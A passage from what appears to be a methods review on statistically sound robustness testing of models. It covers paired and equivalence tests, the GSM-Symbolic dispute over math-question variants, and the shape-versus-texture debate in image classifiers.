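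Averaging several runs reduces only the prediction noise. If 0.10 of Model B's variance of 0.14 is prediction noise, averaging ten runs of each set would lower the standard error from 1.18 to 0.71 points, and no number of runs could bring it below 0.63. Wang found that prediction noise was usually the larger part of the variance when comparing two language models on the same questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by about 11 points to reach p < 0.05 without pairing. Pairing lowers this to about 8 points, and combining pairing with averaging lowers it to between 2 and 4.

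Faghih and colleagues had the models always choose the most probable next word, so deliberate random sampling can't explain their flips. However, a nearly undecided model may change its answer after any edit. Yang and colleagues therefore compare each edit with a harmless paraphrase. On 919 patient descriptions, swapping the patient's gender changed 14.9% of the diagnostic answers of the language model DeepSeek-R1, while paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant.

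The paraphrase has to change about as much of the text as the main edit does. In one study, increasing the share of changed words and word parts from 5% to 60% raised the flip rate on one medical question from 6% to 14%. The same study tested four kinds of edit on three medical questions with two models. In 14 of the 24 combinations, the edit changed the answers more than rerunning the same text did, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than a matched paraphrase did. Rerunning the original is therefore too weak a baseline for claims about a particular cue.

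Equal flip rates don't prove that gender has no effect, because a paraphrase might change answers in both directions while a gender swap always changes them in the same direction. The 24 combinations also use only 100 patient descriptions, and some paraphrases may have altered the meaning, which would make the baseline too high.

### Several variants of each example

If a tester writes five paraphrases of each of 200 questions, the 1,000 pairs are not independent. A model that misunderstands a question will probably fail on several of its paraphrases, and all five pairs share the same original answer. In the extreme case, where the five pairs always give the same result, the 1,000 pairs provide only as much information as 200. Model A's interval would then widen from [1.7, 6.3] points to about [−1.2, 9.2], and the gap would no longer be significant.

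A cluster bootstrap resamples whole questions rather than individual pairs, because variants of the same question are not independent. The tester draws 200 questions at random from the 200 in the set, with replacement, and includes all the variants of each question drawn. They calculate the gap, repeat the draw several thousand times, and use the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

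The groups can be larger than a single question. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) has 262 paraphrased prompts in 34 families of related situations, with four answers to each prompt, and calculates its intervals by family. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) likewise resampled whole question templates when they reanalysed maths problems with 50 variants each.

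It is also better to average the scores for each question's variants before averaging across questions. Otherwise, questions with more surviving paraphrases get more weight, and those are probably the questions that were easiest to paraphrase.

### Many transformations

Suppose a tester tries 20 harmless, independent transformations, and each flips 14% of 1,000 pairs, as in Model B's results. Each measured gap has a standard error of 1.18 points, and the largest of the 20 will be about 2.2 points on average. The chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 is 64%. In practice the gaps are not fully independent, because they are all measured against the same original answers. If the model's score on the original set is high by chance, all 20 gaps will be too large.

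The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. With 20 tests, Model A's p-value of 0.0007 would become 0.014, which is still significant. The Holm correction, which Długosz and colleagues used, multiplies the smallest p-value by 20, the next by 19 and so on, so it misses fewer real effects. Neither correction changes the size of the largest gap, which will usually be an overestimate. The tester can get a fairer estimate by repeating that transformation on new examples.

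*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) reports 720 McNemar tests of whether language models answer exam questions differently when told to take on personas of different sexes, ethnicities or migrant backgrounds. Only five were significant before correction and two afterwards. If there were no real effects and every test could reach p < 0.05, about 36 would be expected to do so by chance. Some tests may have had too few flips to reach that level, since an exact test needs at least six, and if there are only six, they must all be in the same direction.

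### Very high and very low accuracy

The same gap can mean different things at different levels of accuracy. A fall from 87% to 83% raises the error rate by about a third, from 13% to 17%. A fall from 99% to 95% is also 4 points, but it multiplies the error rate by five, from 1% to 5%. Reporting both accuracies lets the reader see the difference.

A model's accuracy can't fall much if it is already very low. Qwen-3 0.6B answered practically none of the SimpleQA questions correctly in either form, so Faghih and colleagues found no accuracy gap, but 9.1% of its grades changed between "incorrect" and "not attempted". Similarly, if a two-class model scores 52%, removing a cue can lower its accuracy by only about 2 points, to the level of guessing, although contradicting the cue could lower it further.

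If a model scores 100% on the original test set, its predictions can only flip from right to wrong. On an easy set, removing the cue may also cause no flips, because the rest of the input is enough to identify the label. The probability of the correct label may still fall, for example from 0.999 to 0.95, so comparing probabilities is more informative here than counting flips. Harder examples would also help, if the tester chooses them without looking at which ones the model got right.

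### Supporting a claim of no gap

Model B's McNemar test gives a p-value of 1, but a high p-value doesn't show that there is no gap. With 20 pairs, even a serious loss of accuracy could easily fail to reach significance. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so the tester has to show that any gap is smaller than some margin m. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

1. The first test tries to reject the possibility that the gap is m or more.
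2. The second tries to reject the possibility that it is −m or less.

If both one-sided tests reject their null hypotheses at the 5% level, the tester can claim equivalence within ±m. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m.

Model B's 90% interval runs from −1.95 to 1.95 points, so the model just passes with a margin of 2 points. With 71 losses and 69 gains instead of 70 of each, the interval would be about −1.7 to 2.1, and the model would fail. Even if the true gap is zero, a model tested on 1,000 pairs with 14% flips has only about a 4% chance of passing at this margin.

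If the true gap is zero and the margin is 2 points, an 80% chance of passing both tests requires about 3,000 pairs. Singh calculates that 2,164 are enough, but the formula allows for failure in only one of the two tests. With 2,164 pairs, each test has a 20% chance of failing, so the chance of passing both is 60%. Halving the margin to 1 point would raise the requirement from about 3,000 pairs to about 12,000.

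A gap can be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. Model A's 90% interval is about 2.1 to 5.9 points, so its gap is above zero but within a margin of 6 points. *NOLLI* (2026) reports similar results for puzzles in English and Korean. McNemar's test found differences for four models, the largest of which was 4.8 points, but all 12 models compared passed the equivalence test with a margin of 10 points.

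A tester who chooses the margin after seeing the interval can always make the model pass, so the written plan should include the margin and the reason for it. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original, and none had a numerical margin stated in advance.

*The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality. It justifies this margin as about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the usual disagreement between human raters. *GENIE* (2026), a method for measuring the novelty of stories, also uses 0.2 standard deviations when testing whether paraphrasing changes the scores. One rival measure passed this test even though paraphrasing had a standardised effect of 1.25, larger than the effect of any deliberate change to the story, probably because the paraphrases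 shifted nearly every score by a similar small amount. Readers can more easily judge whether a margin is reasonable if the tester states it in the original units.

The margin for accuracy should be the largest loss that would be acceptable in use, and it shouldn't be smaller than the error that faulty labels could cause. If a check of 200 pairs finds no faulty labels, undetected ones could still create a false gap of 1.1 points, so passing with a margin of 1 point would mean little.

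Passing shows only that the overall gap is small. If all of Model B's losses were on positive reviews and all of its gains on negative ones, its accuracy would fall by 14 points on positive reviews and rise by 14 points on negative ones, but it would still pass with an overall margin of 2 points. The tester should therefore also set a margin for each class, and a separate limit on flips if individual answers need to be stable.

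## When transformed questions are harder: the GSM-Symbolic dispute

Even when the gap between scores on the original and transformed questions is too large to be due to chance, a misleading cue may not be the cause. The transformed questions may be harder, or the model may have been trained on the originals. Both possibilities are central to a dispute over GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics test for language models that researchers at Apple published in October 2024.

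These models write out a solution that ends with a number, so they aren't classifiers. Since each answer is either right or wrong, the tester can still calculate an accuracy gap and count correctness flips. But changing the numbers in a question also changes its correct answer, so the transformation isn't strictly label-preserving. The comparison also depends on the two versions being equally hard.

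### A hundred questions as templates

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from the GSM8K test set into templates. In one original question, a child has 62 toys: 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and an unknown number of bouncy balls. The template replaces the names and numbers with variables and calculates the new answer. The researchers generated 50 variants from each template, making 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models. Most were small open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. The rest were OpenAI models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview.

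Mirzadeh and colleagues counted 21 of the 25 models whose score on the original questions was above the centre of their 50 variant scores. Scores also varied between the variant sets. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. The researchers took both findings as signs that the models don't reason, and hypothesized that language models reproduce solution steps from their training data.

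The variation between sets is weak evidence for that. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov, 2025) points out that scores on 100 questions vary by chance. If a model had an 82% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores would have a standard deviation of 3.8 points across sets. Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82.1%, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

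The paper contains two other experiments that people often confuse with the main one. In the first, the researchers added one or two conditions to each question, such as another price change during a phone call. In the second, they added a clause that should not affect the answer. For instance, a question about how many kiwis Oliver picked includes the detail that five were smaller than average, and some models subtracted those five.

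| Model | Originals | Variants | One more condition | Two more conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 64.8% | 44.8% | 22.4% |
| Mathstral 7B | 80.0% | 74.0% | 57.4% | 35.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

The largest drops in score, including the widely quoted 65 points, come from adding irrelevant clauses to the questions. Questions with more conditions take more steps to solve, so lower scores on them are expected. Only the first two columns of scores are for questions meant to be equally hard.

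### Memorised questions

Contamination is the presence of test examples, or close copies, in a model's training data. GSM8K is popular and public, and Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation of the gap. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 questions and has memorised the answers to 8 of the other 20. It would score 88% on the originals and about 80% on the variants. The lower score is a fair measure of the model's ability, because it can solve 80% of questions it hasn't seen.

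Further tests could help separate this from dependence on wording and from harder numbers:

| Test | If the model memorised originals | If it depends on familiar wording | If the new numbers are harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change only the names | Little or no fall | Fall | No fall |
| Change the numbers but not their size | Fall | Perhaps a fall | No fall |
| Make variants of unpublished questions | No fall | Fall | Fall |

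The first test, which changes only the names, can mislead because the correct answer stays the same. A model that has memorised "14" for the toy question will still be right when the child's name changes. When Mirzadeh and colleagues ran this test, the variant scores centred close to the original score. Scores fell further when the numbers changed. This pattern counts against a strong dependence on names, but either memorised answers or harder arithmetic would produce it.

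The third test is the most informative. Suppose a model scores 88% on the old questions and 82% on their variants, but 83% on unpublished questions and 81% on variants of those. Memorisation could then account for about 4 of the 6 points lost on the old questions, provided that changing the numbers makes both sets harder by the same amount. A tester could also check whether the model's wrong answers match the original ones. If a model still answers "14" to a question about toys after the correct answer has changed from 14 to 105, it has probably recalled the original.

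### Larger numbers

Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template for the toy question can't generate the question it came from. The original has a total of 62 and an answer of 14, but the template draws totals between 100 and 500 and produces answers from 85 to 200.

To see how much number size could matter, they gave two models simple additions and estimated how accuracy falls as numbers get longer. They then calculated the chance of getting all three operations in the toy question right. For Phi-3.5-mini, it was 86.6% with numbers near the original ones and 82.1% with the template's. That 4.5-point difference is not far below the model's whole gap of 5.9 points. For Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. Because this is one template out of 100, it shows only that number size could explain a gap.

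Długosz and colleagues, whose 2026 reanalysis is discussed under scoring, checked all 100. They extracted the whole numbers from the question texts and found a clear shift towards larger numbers in the variants. The share of numbers at or below a given size is as much as 12 percentage points lower in the variants.

### How uncertain is the original score?

Each model answered 5,000 variants but only 100 originals, and much of the statistical argument is about how to treat the score on the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a one-sample t-test, which assumes that score is exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, the standard error of the average variant score is 3.38/√50, or 0.48 points, so the 5.9-point gap between the two scores is about 12 standard errors and looks overwhelming.

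But the original questions use only one set of names and numbers, and scores on such sets have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. The original score is 1.7 standard deviations above the average. A random set would score at least that far from the average, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

Ivanova and colleagues treated the original score as uncertain too, and found a significant difference for only four of the 25 models. Three did worse on the variants and one, Llama 3 8B, did better. Two of these four results probably come from mistakes in the published table, which lists exactly the same variant score and standard deviation for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B as for their instruction-tuned versions. When Długosz and colleagues ran the models themselves, Gemma 7B's gap was 0.3 points instead of 24.4, and Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points instead of gaining 13.6.

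Testing models one at a time can miss a small decline that they share. Ivanova and colleagues therefore also tested seven models together, one from each family, and found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 with the largest model of each family, 0.078 with the smallest). In the reanalysis, 19 of 20 models scored lower on the variants. However, all of them answered the same 100 original questions, so if those happen to have easier numbers, every model will score lower on the variants.

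### Two statistical models

The test that Ivanova and colleagues used for single models treats originals and variants as unrelated samples, which throws away the pairing. Długosz and colleagues kept it by fitting a mixed-effects model, a regression with a separate term for each template. They did this for 20 open-weight models. In its basic form, the regression is

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βVᵢⱼ + uᵢ

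Here pᵢⱼ is the probability that the language model correctly answers version j of template i, and V is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. uᵢ represents how easy template i is for the language model, and is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation that the regression estimates. β is the effect of being a variant after adjusting for how easy the template is.

The second regression adds a measure N of how large the whole numbers in the question are:

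log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = α + βVᵢⱼ + γNᵢⱼ + uᵢ

Now β compares an original with a variant whose numbers are the same size. If larger numbers caused the whole gap, β should fall to about zero.

Raising e to the power β gives an odds ratio. A ratio of 0.5 would lower an 80% chance of a correct answer (odds of 4 to 1) to 67% (2 to 1). Overall accuracy falls by less, because on many templates a model is nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

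Eight of the 20 models had a significant variant effect in the first regression:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio (p) | Odds ratio with number size controlled (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 (<0.001) | 0.31 (<0.001) |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 (0.013) | 0.59 (0.239) |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 (0.030) | 0.49 (0.081) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 (0.024) | 0.40 (0.013) |
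| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 (0.042) | 0.49 (0.046) |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 (0.026) | 0.45 (0.013) |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 (0.043) | 0.58 (0.133) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 (0.025) | 0.66 (0.207) |

Four of the eight effects remained significant after controlling for number size. The p-values in the table aren't corrected for the number of models tested. With a Holm correction, only Phi-2's effect is significant in either regression.

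Długosz and colleagues say that number size accounts for the significance of the other four effects, which is a weaker claim than saying it accounts for the effects themselves. For Phi-3.5-mini, the control removed about half of the effect on the log-odds scale. For Gemma 2B, the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, and the p-value rose above 0.05 because it was already close. However, N ignores fractions, decimals and the kind of arithmetic involved, so β may still include some extra difficulty.

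The 12 non-significant results also do not show that those models had no gap. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, lost 7.1 points with a p-value of 0.078, and 100 original questions are too few to tell whether a drop of that size is due to chance.

### Changing the prompt

The original test shows each model eight worked examples before the question. Długosz and colleagues rewrote these examples in four ways and retested the eight models. One version put each calculation on its own line, and another first listed the known quantities and what to find. The other two replaced the worked solutions with short Python functions, one plain and one annotated, so that the model wrote a program and the computer did the arithmetic.

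For five of the eight models, the effect was no longer significant in any of the four formats. It remained significant for Phi-2 and Gemma 2B in at least one of the ordinary-language formats, and for Phi-3.5-mini in the plain Python format. Phi-2 lost 20.3 points on the variants with the original prompt but gained 3.6 with the plain Python prompt. The effect of number size was also no longer significant for any of the eight models in either Python format. These results suggest that Phi-2 was mostly failing at arithmetic, although writing a program might also stop a model from reciting a memorised solution.

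The five disappearances are weaker evidence than they seem. The researchers retested these models because their first results were significant, and effects selected in that way tend to shrink when measured again. Some of the gaps also remained sizeable, such as a 5.5-point loss for Gemma 2 9B in one format. Llama 3 8B often gave no answer in the two ordinary-language formats, and its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% and 16%, which left little room for a gap.

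For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the effect appeared only with the original prompt and didn't depend on number size. The only explanation Długosz and colleagues could find for these two models was patterns learned from training data. They offer this as a hypothesis because they observed only the models' answers.

### The authors' reply

In the later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend both the numbers and the statistics. They acknowledge that the variants have more three-digit answers than GSM8K, but argue that modern models handle such arithmetic easily. When they checked the equations in Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants.

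That difference is small for one equation but grows over a whole solution. If a solution takes four calculations and any slip makes the answer wrong, about 95.7% of solutions would have no slips on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. Arithmetic slips would then lower accuracy by 2.3 points. The paper reports a gap of 7.9 points for the instruction-trained Gemma 2 9B, while Długosz and colleagues measured 3.4. So the defence is reasonable for this model, at least on the paper's own figures. It doesn't apply to Phi-2 or Phi-3.5-mini, whose accuracy does depend on number size.

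In their reply, Mirzadeh and colleagues respond to the statistical argument of Ivanova and colleagues but not to the mixed-effects reanalysis. They concede that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a question should answer it correctly whatever names it uses, and someone who doesn't should fail every time, so a model's answers to one question should not vary like coin tosses. They show that Gemma 2 9B sometimes fails a question with new names after solving the original.

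This is a good argument about consistency, and renaming doesn't make the arithmetic harder. But it concerns answers that flip between correct and incorrect, while the disputed claim was about a fall in accuracy. It also doesn't compare these flips with those caused by another harmless edit.

The paper's evidence supports the narrower conclusion that these models could solve one version of a question and still fail another. Phi-2's drop in accuracy is also well established, though arithmetic may explain much of it. The evidence doesn't support the claim that models in general lost accuracy because they could not reason. For most of them the drop is uncertain, and where it is clearer, the explanation seems to differ from model to model.

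### Newer models

*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026), from November, still cites the lower scores on GSM-Symbolic as a sign that models memorised part of GSM8K. In *From Implicit to Explicit* (2026), three small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including Qwen3-4B, did worse on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, even after extra training. The larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic questions could also be contributing to those results.

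*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) avoided that problem by keeping the numbers the same. The study altered the same 100 questions through paraphrasing, typing errors, new layouts and other changes, and tested four models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The stronger models performed well despite surface changes to the text. Collapse in this study means accuracy below 80% of a model's starting level, so a model that starts at 95% could lose 19 points without collapsing. Because a memorised answer would still be correct, the study tests the effect of wording, not contamination.

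Apple did not release its questions with irrelevant clauses, so *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 945 variants. It then tested Opus 4.6, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and the 2024 version of GPT-4o. With all the clauses included, accuracy dropped much as it had in the original paper. GPT-5.5 then judged which clauses were truly irrelevant and kept only 117. In one rejected clause, three of a player's baskets turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the correct total. On the remaining questions, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically significant.

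The drop vanished even for GPT-4o, a model from the original study, so progress since 2024 can't be the whole explanation. Many of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous question. But 117 questions are too few to rule out a loss of a few points, and a second judge would have kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12%. Some of Apple's examples were also unambiguous. In one, o1-preview had to calculate what a customer should pay now. The question included the irrelevant fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and the model subtracted the 10%.

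None of these studies compares a leading 2026 model's accuracy on the original questions with its accuracy on the variants. The nearest result comes from a different test, *A2RBench* (2026), which generates abstract reasoning puzzles and then makes variants of them. Gemini 3 Pro solved 39.8% of the original puzzles and 41.0% of the variants, and GPT-5 solved 38.9% and 39.0%. Replacing the symbols in a puzzle had a larger effect, lowering Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy by 4.6 points and GPT-5's by 17.7.

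## Comparing reliance on two features: the shape and texture dispute

To find out which of two features matters more to a model, a tester can alter each in turn and compare the performance gaps, but the larger gap may just come from the harsher alteration. This problem affects a long dispute about whether image classifiers depend more on an object's shape or on its surface texture, such as fur or wood grain. Studies that used different transformations have reached opposite conclusions.

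### A cat with elephant skin

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the dominant image classifiers of the 2010s, scan a picture with small filters and combine the results. Many researchers assumed that CNNs recognise objects by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this assumption on four networks trained on ImageNet.

They tried removing texture by turning objects into black silhouettes or line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on both, but such pictures look so unlike photographs that unfamiliarity could explain the difference. They therefore used a style-transfer program, which repaints one picture in the style of another, to make images whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as the outline of a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images from 16 classes, using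 only source pictures that all four networks had classified correctly.

Ten people and the four networks then labelled the images. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and between 17.2% and 42.9% for the other three networks.

These images have no agreed label. A cat with elephant skin is a "cat" only if one has already decided that shape defines the class, and Geirhos and colleagues told the participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues, by contrast, could mark their models' answers, because vulnerable code was still vulnerable after they gave it the variable names of safe code. The shape and texture experiment therefore has no accuracy on a transformed set, and so no gap from accuracy on the original set. It measures preference, meaning which cue determines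 the answer when shape and texture conflict.

A model can favour a cue without depending on it. Suppose a classifier can recognise every object from its shape alone or its texture alone, but always follows texture when the two conflict. Removing the texture from ordinary photographs wouldn't lower its accuracy. Real networks may be partly like this. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) found that information about shape was still present inside networks whose answers followed texture, and that the preference for texture depended heavily on how developers had altered the training images.

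### Problems with the conflict images

Later researchers questioned whether the images compared shape and texture fairly. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the program painted the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture covered more of the picture than the shape did. The texture also included colours and pieces of outline. The human participants answered using buttons that showed icons of the 16 classes, which may have encouraged them to think about shape.

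One of Geirhos and colleagues' own control experiments is consistent with the complaint about backgrounds. When they cut textures into the outlines of objects and left the surroundings white, the networks' texture bias was weaker. However, they found these images harder to interpret because shape and texture were less clearly distinct.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, measured some of these problems. They found that a network's success with a class's texture was correlated with how well it recognised that class from outlines alone. The two should be unrelated if the program had separated the cues cleanly, so the correlation suggests that the textures still contained some shape information. The program uses a neural network's internal features to define style and content, so its division was not guaranteed to match a human one. *Shape Bias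 and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition* (2025) avoids this dependence by using a test procedure without deep learning.

Kim and colleagues also asked 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the conflict images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time but the texture only 42%. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

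These figures cast doubt on the original result for humans. People may have chosen the shape 95.9% of the time partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. Geirhos and colleagues had also asked a separate group to ignore shape and report the texture, but this group still tended to report the shape. The researchers took this to mean that people find shape very hard to ignore, but unrecognisable textures would produce the same result.

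### What the shape score leaves out

The usual score for these images is the shape share:

shape share = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ)

Here nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ the number that match the texture. Other answers are not counted. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that names the shape on 8% of images and the texture on 2%. Its shape share is 80%, the same as that of a model that names the shape on 80% and the texture on 20%, although the first model names either one on only 10% of images.

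The shape share can therefore rise because a model has become worse at recognising textures. When Kim and colleagues stored ResNet models at lower and lower numerical precision, the models' accuracy on ordinary photographs fell while their shape share on the conflict images rose. Shape recognition and texture recognition both declined on new test images that measure them separately.

The list of permitted answers also affects the result. ImageNet networks choose among 1,000 classes, but the conflict test considers only a small set. If a network ranks "rabbit" first and "cat" second, and "rabbit" isn't on the list, the test records "cat". With all classes allowed, the convolutional networks in Kim and colleagues' study named the shape on an average of 4% of conflict images and the texture on 21%. With the restricted list, the averages were 20% and 30%. The shape share calculated from these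 averages rises from 16% to 40% with the restricted list, although the networks and images are the same.

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows the model one cue at a time. The shape images are white outlines on black, and the texture images are rearranged patches from inside an object. The score for each cue is the average of 1/r, where r is the position of the correct class in the model's full ranking, so a correct class in second place earns 0.5. The texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of the two scores. For a ResNet-50 it was 0.49, or nearly even, compared with 0.77 on the conflict images.

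This balance depends on the choice of classes. The shape images show objects with distinctive outlines, such as hourglasses, and the texture images show things with distinctive surfaces, such as strawberries. An easier set of textures would raise the 0.49. Kim and colleagues defend their measure by showing that it shifts towards shape after training methods meant to encourage reliance on shape, whereas several rival measures, including one from Burgert and colleagues, do not show the expected pattern. This defence assumes that the training methods work, which is one of the things a tester would want to use such a measure to check.

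### Suppressing one feature at a time

Burgert and colleagues dropped the conflict and returned to ordinary photographs with known labels. They weakened one feature at a time and measured reliance by how much accuracy remained. Their test set had 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 classes, and four transformations:

- To disrupt global shape, they cut each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
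- To disrupt local shape, they did the same with a 6×6 grid.
- To suppress texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but tries to keep edges sharp.
- To suppress colour, they converted the image to shades of grey.

Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written class names instead of icons. The table gives accuracy on the altered images as a percentage of accuracy on the originals:

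| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy on images with little texture, but only 28% on images with their local shapes broken up. Burgert and colleagues concluded that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in preference for texture. Modern training reduced this reliance on local shape. CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with captions, came closest to the human results.

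The comparison between columns is less reliable. The standard ResNet-50 lost slightly more from the texture filter than from the 3×3 shuffle, and far more from the 6×6 shuffle than from either. A tester who had used only the 3×3 shuffle would have ranked texture just ahead of shape. The 6×6 shuffle also hurt people's performance much more than the filter did, which could mean that people rely on local shape too, or that the 6×6 shuffle destroys more of the picture.

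Burgert and colleagues' own checks suggest that the shuffle removes more shape information than smoothing removes texture. They used fine detail to measure texture and the preservation of edges to measure shape, with the original photograph set to 1 on both. Smoothing, at nearly the same setting as in the main test, reduced the texture measure to 0.52, and the 6×6 shuffle reduced the shape measure to 0.18. The comparison is only approximate because the two measures don't share a scale.

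Shuffling also creates straight edges where the pieces meet. As a control transformation, Burgert and colleagues copied these edges onto the unshuffled photographs. With an 8×8 grid, the standard ResNet-50 scored 0.54 with the edges alone and 0.07 with the pieces shuffled. They correctly say that the edges can't explain the whole loss, but the edges alone produced nearly half of it. The edges lowered ConvNeXtV2's score much less, to 0.91.

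The choice of photographs may matter as well. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, and an easy photograph probably contains several good cues, so removing one has little effect. When Burgert and colleagues repeated the test across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, the average class kept 62% of its accuracy under texture suppression and 24% under local shape suppression. The order was the same for 88% of classes, but the test used the same two unequal transformations.

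### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to put the transformations on a common scale in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*. They show that measures of edges and fine detail can't provide this scale, because moving a photograph sideways by five pixels sharply lowers its shape-preservation scores even though the object is still easy to recognize.

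Their alternative, the Semantic Degradation Index (SDI), estimates how much harder a transformation makes it to tell the classes apart:

1. A program without a neural network describes each photograph as a list of numbers. It records how strongly brightness and colour vary at several scales, in the whole image and in smaller regions of it.
2. A statistical method called linear discriminant analysis finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 classes in the original photographs. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with up to 15 dimensions.
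3. The program places the altered photographs in the same space and measures how well the classes still separate.

The measure of separation is a ratio J = S_B / S_W, where

S_B = Σₖ nₖ ‖μₖ − μ‖²

S_W = Σₖ Σᵢ ‖zᵢ − μₖ‖², with i running over the images in class k

In these formulas, zᵢ is the position of image i, μₖ is the average position of class k, μ is the average of all the images, and nₖ is the number of images in the class. S_B is large when the classes lie far apart, and S_W is large when the images within each class are scattered. (Jiang and colleagues also add a tiny constant to S_W to avoid division by zero.) The index is then

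SDI = 1 − J_altered / J_original

If a transformation lowers J from 4 to 1, the SDI is 0.75. If it leaves J unchanged, the SDI is 0.

Jiang and colleagues used blur to suppress texture and grid distortion to suppress shape, each at many strengths. Grid distortion bends the image as if it were printed on a rubber sheet. For each setting, they calculated the SDI and the share of accuracy that a model kept. At similar SDI values, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy with blur than with distortion. Jiang and colleagues conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of the 2025 result.

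### Did matching cause the reversal?

Jiang and colleagues changed the shape transformation as well as adding the index. They replaced shuffling with distortion because shuffling mixes objects with their backgrounds and adds false edges. That is a good reason, but it makes the two studies hard to compare. Their preliminary results, with one fixed setting for each transformation and no matching, already look different from those of 2025:

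| Network | Accuracy kept with blur | Accuracy kept with distortion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 64.1% | 72.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 64.4% | 74.5% |
| EfficientNet | 75.5% | 72.7% |
| InceptionV3 | 66.5% | 70.0% |
| MobileNetV4 | 71.0% | 72.1% |

Four of the five networks lost more from blur even before the transformations were matched by SDI, and matching changed the order only for EfficientNet. Most of the reversal therefore seems to come from the new transformations or the settings chosen for them. Isolating the effect of matching would require calculating the SDI for the original shuffle and smoothing filter and comparing the two at equal values.

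Blur is also a poor way to isolate texture. At the fixed setting, it reduced one measure of shape preservation to 0.79 and another to 0.57. The networks may therefore have lost some accuracy because the outlines were blurred. Distortion had a smaller effect on the measures of texture, which stayed at about 0.81.

The SDI depends on how the program describes the images. Its features are tied to regions of the picture, so an edge that moves into a neighbouring region can register as lost information, even though a neural network or a person may still recognise the distorted object easily. If the SDI overstates the damage from distortion, distorted images would be easier to classify than blurred images with the same SDI value, and the networks would appear to rely more on texture even if they used both features equally. Jiang and colleagues got broadly similar trends with three other measures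 of class separation, which supports their choice of ratio more than their choice of features.

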